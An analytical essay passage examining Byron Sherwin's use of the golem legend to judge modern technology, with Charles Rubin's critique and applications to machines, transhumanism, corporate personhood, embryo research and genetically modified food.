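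The lesson about control does depend on the stories, and it is the hardest to apply. Elijah of Chelm could still stop his golem, but he discovered the danger only once it was growing, and he was injured. Sherwin accepted risk but ruled out anything uncontrollable. He gave no test for telling in advance whether a new invention would be merely risky or uncontrollable, and people who disagree about a technology often disagree about this.

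### Charles Rubin's critique

Rubin discussed *Golems Among Us* at length and fairly sympathetically in his 2013 essay. He admired Sherwin for asking when, whether and why people should use their powers, and he agreed that science alone cannot answer those questions. But he found it hard to tell whether Sherwin had derived his conclusions from the legend or read the legend in light of conclusions he already held.

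Rubin first challenges the word "partner". The Talmud applies it to a truthful judge, not a maker, and Rubin stresses that even the judge is only "as if" he were God's partner. Rubin also cites a rabbinic commentary on Genesis that seems to discourage improving on creation. In it, visitors to a king's palace might say that a pillar should be taller, but nobody wishes the human body had three eyes.

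This weakens the slogan more than the argument, because Sherwin's 2007 article made its case from Genesis and Loew without using the judge. But Rubin also challenges the argument from Loew. Loew assumed a moral and spiritual order under God, in which human creativity meant carrying out God's will as expressed in Jewish law. Rubin argues that if God were removed from the sentences Sherwin quoted, nearly all transhumanists, who hope to surpass the human body and mind through technology, could agree with them. Sherwin opposed transhumanism but welcomed much genetic engineering, which in Rubin's view applies the same logic to molecules.

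Rubin next objects that most traditional golems had no practical use, relying on the historian Moshe Idel, who found no substantial one in the overwhelming majority of the texts he studied. Bilski, in *Jewish Mysticism*, a chapter of a Jewish Museum Berlin exhibition catalogue, agrees that medieval mystics cared more about the procedure than about anything a golem could do. Rubin concludes that they made golems as an act of piety and study. Wanting nothing practical from a golem might even have been a sign of a wise maker. The calf is an exception, but many later writers on golems took little or no interest in it.

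Six years before Rubin's essay, Sherwin had already conceded that the early golems seemed to serve no practical purpose except to demonstrate their makers' mystical skill. His practical lessons rely on the calf and on the later stories about Elijah and Loew, and Rubin allows that the calf supports him better. Meiri's permission doesn't depend on a mystical motive either. Sherwin does lose some of the authority of age, because, as Rubin points out, his useful golem is not typical of some 1,500 years of Jewish thinking on the subject.

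How much this matters depends on whether the legend has a correct version. Thorstensen thinks stories get their meaning from the settings in which people use them, and cites the view that no golem text is the "true" one. If Thorstensen is right, Sherwin was free to make a new golem for the age of biotechnology. But Sherwin would then have had little basis for his complaint that Frankenstein had "distorted" the legend, because the monsters in comics would be just as legitimate as his own version.

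Rubin also finds the golem an odd emblem for improving the world. It usually can't speak or reproduce, so it shows the limits of even the best human makers. Sherwin's 2007 article contains a partial answer. It cites Gershon Hanokh Leiner of Radzyn, a nineteenth-century Hasidic master who held that a golem could become human in every respect. But Sherwin presents this as a minority view, and although Adam also started as a golem, God rather than a human maker turned him into a man.

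The objection about piety is harder to answer. In the traditional stories, only a few exceptionally learned and devout people could make a golem, after a lifetime of discipline. Rubin suggests that this may be why so little goes wrong in the stories. Sherwin acknowledged that the makers needed "highly developed moral and spiritual character", but his conditions for not "playing God" mostly require the right attitude, which is much easier to achieve. Rubin notes that Sherwin did not propose sending even Jewish scientists and engineers to a yeshiva, a school of Talmud, before they started work.

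Sherwin could answer this only with his lesson about wisdom, which just restates the problem. He criticised modern followers of Prometheus for separating technical knowledge from moral wisdom, but in the 2007 article he does not explain how an ordinary engineer would acquire that wisdom, or what should happen when people who lack it can make golems anyway.

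## What he argued about machines, corporations and biotechnology

Sherwin thought that people were already making golems in great numbers, whether or not they had the wisdom for it. In 2007 he wrote that we live in "the age of the golem". His examples included a personal computer, a stem cell, an ear of modified corn, a multinational corporation and a nation-state. He had used the word just as broadly in *Golems Among Us* (2004), which has separate chapters on "organic" golems (modified food and genes), "test-tube" golems (stem cells and clones), "mechanical" golems and "corporate" golems.

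In a line that booksellers quote, Holstein and Knobel called Sherwin's book provocative because it used a legend about new beings to assess "all human power and potential". But if a soybean and a government are both golems, calling something a golem gives little guidance on how to treat it. The comparison helps only where a particular story or ruling about golems fits the modern case, and some of Sherwin's cases fit much better than others.

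### Machines

Sherwin considered robots and computers the most common golems of his time. He thought the idea of mechanical golems was old, and cited a medieval legend in which Solomon ibn Gabirol, an eleventh-century poet and philosopher, made the first one.

In the 2004 book he asked what sort of thing an intelligent machine would be. He answered that such machines could be "a species of their own, with their own unique status". Sherwin thought resemblance to people was the wrong thing to look for. Parents do not expect their children to be duplicates of themselves, he argued, and people should not expect it of machines either. The Forward's reviewer contrasted this view with the worries of thinkers such as Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for a person in conversation. The reviewer liked Sherwin's answer and thought it deflated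 a "philosophical parlor game".

The legal literature on golems gives Sherwin some support, because rabbis who discussed a golem's status took it one question at a time. Jewish Journal lists several of their questions, such as whether a golem could slaughter an animal for kosher meat, whether its corpse would make people ritually impure, and whether a lost object it found would belong to the golem or to its maker. A separate status for machines would presumably also have to be worked out one question at a time.

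Sherwin's 2007 article does not attempt this work, so it is unclear what the "unique status" would include. His retelling of the Prague legend offers a hint. In it, Loew dressed, fed and housed his golem, which Thorstensen takes to mean that an owner should care for such a creature. But Loew also put the golem to rest once he no longer needed it, so this care did not include a right to go on existing.

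The oldest golem story gives his argument less support. Rabbi Zeira's questioning of the mute man Rava made is close to the test Turing proposed, and a golem that answered well would have passed. Sherwin seems to have recognized this problem. In the 2007 article he asked how to tell a human being from a golem if, as the Hasidic master Leiner held, golems can become fully human, and he listed artificial intelligence among the fields making the distinction less clear. He left open whether the golems people make would become humans, as Adam did, or monsters.

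Sherwin was more definite about control. He wrote that the daily challenge is to keep the machines people build for help and protection from harming them or becoming their masters, but he proposed no method. The bioethicist Paul Wolpe, whom Thorstensen quotes, drew a more concrete lesson from the golem legend. In his version, Loew built in a "safety valve": removing one letter from the golem's forehead turned it back into clay. Wolpe was pleased that leading synthetic biologists had put similar safeguards in their products.

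Thorstensen points out that writers who use the golem this way know how the golem stories end but cannot know how a new technology will turn out. He mainly has other authors in mind, but the point applies to Sherwin too, because readers know Loew's golem could be shut down only from a story whose teller included a way to do it.

Some current writing on golems and artificial intelligence still cites Sherwin, though not always carefully. The Dayton Jewish Observer's *What, if not golems?* credits him with the advice that wisdom lies in "knowing when to stop". The phrase is his, but most of the sentence around it is Rubin's summary. The article also presents a warning against imagining that people can create out of nothing as Rubin's own, though Rubin was explaining Sherwin's position. The writer seems to have known Sherwin's book only through Rubin's essay.

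Sherwin also worried about how machines affect the people who live with them. Rubin quotes him as warning that the more people think of themselves as machines, "the more machinelike we will become", and that this could end in the "physical and spiritual suicide of the human race". In 2007 he asked whether human beings had already begun to slip back into the golem state from which the early rabbis said they came. This is a claim about psychology, so testing it would take evidence about how people behave, which stories about golems cannot provide.

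### Transhumanism

In the title of his chapter on machines, Sherwin asks whether humanity is heading for a "postbiological" future, in which minds live in machines or machines take over from people. The publisher's description of the book gives examples of the predictions he had in mind, including lives of 150 years, spare organs, consciousness that survives in cyberspace after death, and an android spouse.

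The Forward's reviewer found such passages overexcited, and complained about a plastic bottle that nanotechnology turns into filet mignon and a reference to the television series *Knight Rider*. More importantly, the reviewer said Sherwin rarely questioned the experts he quoted. That would be a serious flaw in a forecast, but it does less damage to his case against transhumanism, because he thought the aim itself was wrong, whether or not anyone ever achieved it.

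According to Rubin, Sherwin held that surrendering human autonomy to machines violates "human nature, freedom, creativity". He also valued the "uniquely physical and spiritual" way human beings exist, which a mind without a body would lose. He traced the transhumanist hope to a long Western habit of despising the body and an equally old refusal to accept death.

Sherwin added that people who set out to redesign humanity are arrogant because they forget that their creative power comes from God. Rubin doubts that this argument would persuade them. Most transhumanists would reply that Sherwin was judging them by an authority they do not recognise. His arguments about autonomy and the body are more likely to persuade readers who do not share his faith.

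### Corporations

The corporate golem is probably Sherwin's most original application of the legend, and it depends heavily on one text. He began with the definition of a corporation as an artificial person by William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist. Sherwin observed that a golem is also an artificial person, one without a soul. Rubin reports that Sherwin also likened the two because words both create and undo them. A rabbi brings a golem to life with letters, and a corporation can do only what the law allows.

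Sherwin also cited Justice Louis Brandeis, who compared the giant corporation to a Frankenstein monster in a 1933 US Supreme Court dissent. Sherwin added that Brandeis was a direct descendant of Judah Loew.

Sherwin relied on a responsum, a rabbi's written answer to a question of Jewish law, by Zevi Ashkenazi of Amsterdam. Jewish Journal dates it to 1712, although Sherwin placed it in the seventeenth century. Ashkenazi, a descendant of Elijah of Chelm, asked whether a golem could count toward a minyan, the prayer quorum.

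Ashkenazi saw arguments for and against counting a golem toward the quorum. A golem has no human mother, so it cannot be Jewish by birth. But the Talmud treats someone who adopts a child as if he had fathered it, so a golem, as the work of a righteous man's hands, might count as his child. Ashkenazi decided against counting it because nobody considered Rabbi Zeira a murderer for returning Rava's man to dust, which meant the man could not have been human.

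Sherwin read this as a ruling on whether an artificial person can have the legal status of a natural one, and he applied it to American law. From 1886 on, majorities of the Supreme Court gave corporations constitutional rights that had previously belonged to human beings. Many of these came under the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War largely to protect freed slaves. Sherwin argued that large companies were powerful enough to use these rights to override those of actual people, while escaping punishment for acts that would put a person on trial. He sided with Brandeis and two later justices, Hugo Black and William Rehnquist, who had taken a more restrictive view of corporate rights.

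Sherwin wanted to go further than taking away corporations' constitutional rights. He thought they should count only as things that people have made, not even as artificial persons. The Forward quotes him as calling corporate personhood "an unnecessary legal fiction". Rubin explains that Jewish law, as Sherwin understood it, would treat a company as a partnership and its stockholders as the partnership's creditors. Owners and managers would answer directly for wrongdoing, and a corporation that became destructive or outlived its purpose could be destroyed, as a golem could.

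The responsum gives this programme less support than Sherwin thought. Exclusion from the minyan does not show that someone lacks the rights of a person, since traditional law also excludes women and children. Ashkenazi's argument about Zeira is more relevant, but it only shows that unmaking a golem is not murder. Judges who gave corporations rights did not think dissolving a company was murder either. They treated the company as a person for certain legal purposes, and Ashkenazi did not consider whether that is wise.

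Sherwin's appeal to partnership is also open to question, because authorities on Jewish law have understood the modern corporation in several ways, and partnership is only one of them. According to the encyclopaedia article *Legal Person*, the corporation is not a category in the classical sources of Jewish law, and scholars have had mixed success in finding parallels. One candidate is *hekdesh*, the property consecrated to the Temple. Sherwin found partnership attractive because a partnership is barely separate from its members and its manager acts as their agent, so there is always someone to hold responsible.

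If stockholders are creditors, it is hard to see how they would become answerable for the company's actions, since a creditor is not normally responsible for what a borrower does. Legal personhood also helps a company's victims, because they can sue the company itself without tracking down each person involved.

Rubin criticises the chapter's tone. The chapter relies on a warning about "the money power" that is falsely attributed to Abraham Lincoln, and it ends with I. G. Farben, the German chemical conglomerate, and its part in the Holocaust, as an example of what unchecked corporate power can do. Farben committed its worst acts as an ally of a dictatorship, so it is poor evidence about the dangers of American constitutional law. It is a better example of Sherwin's remedy, because after the war the Allies broke up the company and an American tribunal tried its directors as individuals.

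None of this refutes Sherwin's complaint that big companies have too much power and too little accountability. Jewish Currents, in a notice that also appears with Sherwin's book, praised the book for offering "new language" for a commitment to social justice. That seems about right, since the corporate golem expresses the complaint vividly, but the argument for the complaint has to come from law and economics.

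### Embryos and cloning

Sherwin was much more relaxed about reproductive technology. He recalled that in 1978, when the first test-tube baby was born in England, many people condemned in vitro fertilisation (IVF) as unnatural and immoral, and the Illinois legislature declared it a crime, a form of child abuse. Both TIME magazine and journals of Jewish law compared the baby to a golem. By 2007 IVF was almost routine. He told a similar story about gene splicing, which the public feared in the early 1970s and began to accept once it produced synthetic insulin. These cases are a good reason to distrust initial revulsion, but they don't show that the next technology will turn out as well.

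Sherwin's argument about embryos starts from the word "golem", which Moshe Idel had shown means an embryo in many classical Hebrew texts. The dominant view in Jewish law is that a golem is not a human being as long as it remains a golem, and that destroying it is not murder. Sherwin concluded that an early embryo is not a person, disagreeing with members of the US president's bioethics panel who said that embryos are persons "like us". In the book, as quoted by The Forward, he wrote of surplus IVF embryos, "They are what they are, neither more nor less." He applied his conclusion about embryos to abortion as well as stem cell research.

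"Golem" has two meanings here, so rulings about an artificial man do not automatically apply to an embryo. The rulings concern a full-sized artificial man whom most authorities did not expect to become anything else, whereas an embryo in the womb can become a person, which is why people argue about it.

Ashkenazi's responsum gives Sherwin a more direct argument. Ashkenazi's biographer Yosie Levine, quoted in Jewish Journal, summarizes the ruling as holding that an artificial life form is not a human life until it "issues from a human womb". An embryo in a laboratory dish fails that test, so the argument doesn't need the double meaning of "golem". The same test would make a cloned child a human being if a woman gave birth to it. But Sherwin also thought that artificial wombs might one day exist, and a child born from one would apparently be a golem, which is hard to accept.

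According to Rubin, Sherwin wanted stem cell research to go ahead. He preferred that scientists use embryos left over from IVF, with the proper legal releases, rather than embryos grown for research. He required the research to have a worthwhile purpose, above all improving the health of people already alive. Citing "Jewish bioethicists", he also allowed reproductive cloning once it was safe, "under strict regulation, and for specific justified purposes", such as curing disease or giving children to the childless.

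Sherwin compared banning stem cell research to taking away the fire extinguishers while a building burns, because it would mean giving up a chance to improve people's lives. Rubin thinks this is inconsistent with Sherwin's rejection of transhumanism, since transhumanists say the same about their own research. Rubin adds that Sherwin criticised the revolt against death when he discussed machines but not when he discussed cloning, and that he worried about companies turning crops into commodities but was "strangely unimpressed" by the danger of children becoming commodities too.

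Sherwin could reply that he objected to the result, not the method. A person cured with stem cells still has a human body and will still die, while a mind in a computer no longer has a body. That distinction fits the reasons he gave and answers part of the charge. It doesn't resolve cases in between, such as genetic changes that would greatly lengthen life or that parents would choose to give a child an advantage. Rubin notes that Sherwin expressed reservations about eugenics but spent more time on the benefits of genetic screening and therapy. The remark about commodities is harder to answer, because Sherwin's own chapter on corporations gives reasons to expect that companies would sell such services.

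### Genes and modified food

Sherwin likened the golem-maker's letters to the genome. Jewish mystics recombined the four letters of God's name to create life and cure disease, and geneticists recombine the four chemical units of DNA, which they write as G, A, T and C. He thought Arthur C. Clarke's remark that advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic applied here.

The resemblance is mostly superficial. The mystics believed the Hebrew letters themselves had creative power, while G, A, T and C are just labels scientists gave to molecules. God's name also has only three different letters, because one occurs twice. Thorstensen remarks that many humanities scholars would see a big difference between the letters of DNA and those of the Torah. He also cites James Redfield's objection that classical Jewish literature never separates "life" from theology, so applying the golem to modern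 biology is an anachronism.

Thorstensen classifies such uses of old stories with four categories from the historian Jörn Rüsen. A traditional use treats the past as binding, an exemplary use draws general rules from it, a critical use challenges its authority, and a "genetic" use (unrelated to genes) lets a story's meaning change with circumstances. Thorstensen classes Sherwin's reading of the genome as genetic, because the discovery of DNA gave the old ideas about letters a new meaning. But in his conclusion he groups Sherwin with writers who found "identities and continuities" between past and present, which is closer to the traditional use. Both descriptions are partly right, because Sherwin was happy to give the legend new meanings but also wanted the old rulings to keep their authority.

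The Talmud's story of two rabbis who made a calf best fits the case of modified food, since they made it to eat. Sherwin also pointed to the modern benefits of engineered plants. Some repel insects, which reduces the use of harmful chemicals, and scientists were planning others that would break down pollutants or provide biodegradable plastics. He cited an estimate that about 60 percent of food in the United States had already undergone some genetic modification.

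Sherwin suggested that the real threat might come from corporations rather than from biotechnology itself. He took seriously the fear that a few large corporations, mostly American, could come to control the food supply. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, by a single vote, that inventors could patent engineered organisms. Sherwin thought this had opened the way to patents on plants, animals and even human genes. Companies were already restricting what farmers could do with patented seed, with harsh penalties for violations.

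This complicates his criticism of Zambia for refusing American food aid. Sherwin judged the refusal mainly by the safety of the food, which millions of Americans ate every day. A government could accept that the food was safe and still worry about depending on foreign companies for its seed, although that would be a weak reason to turn away food during a famine.
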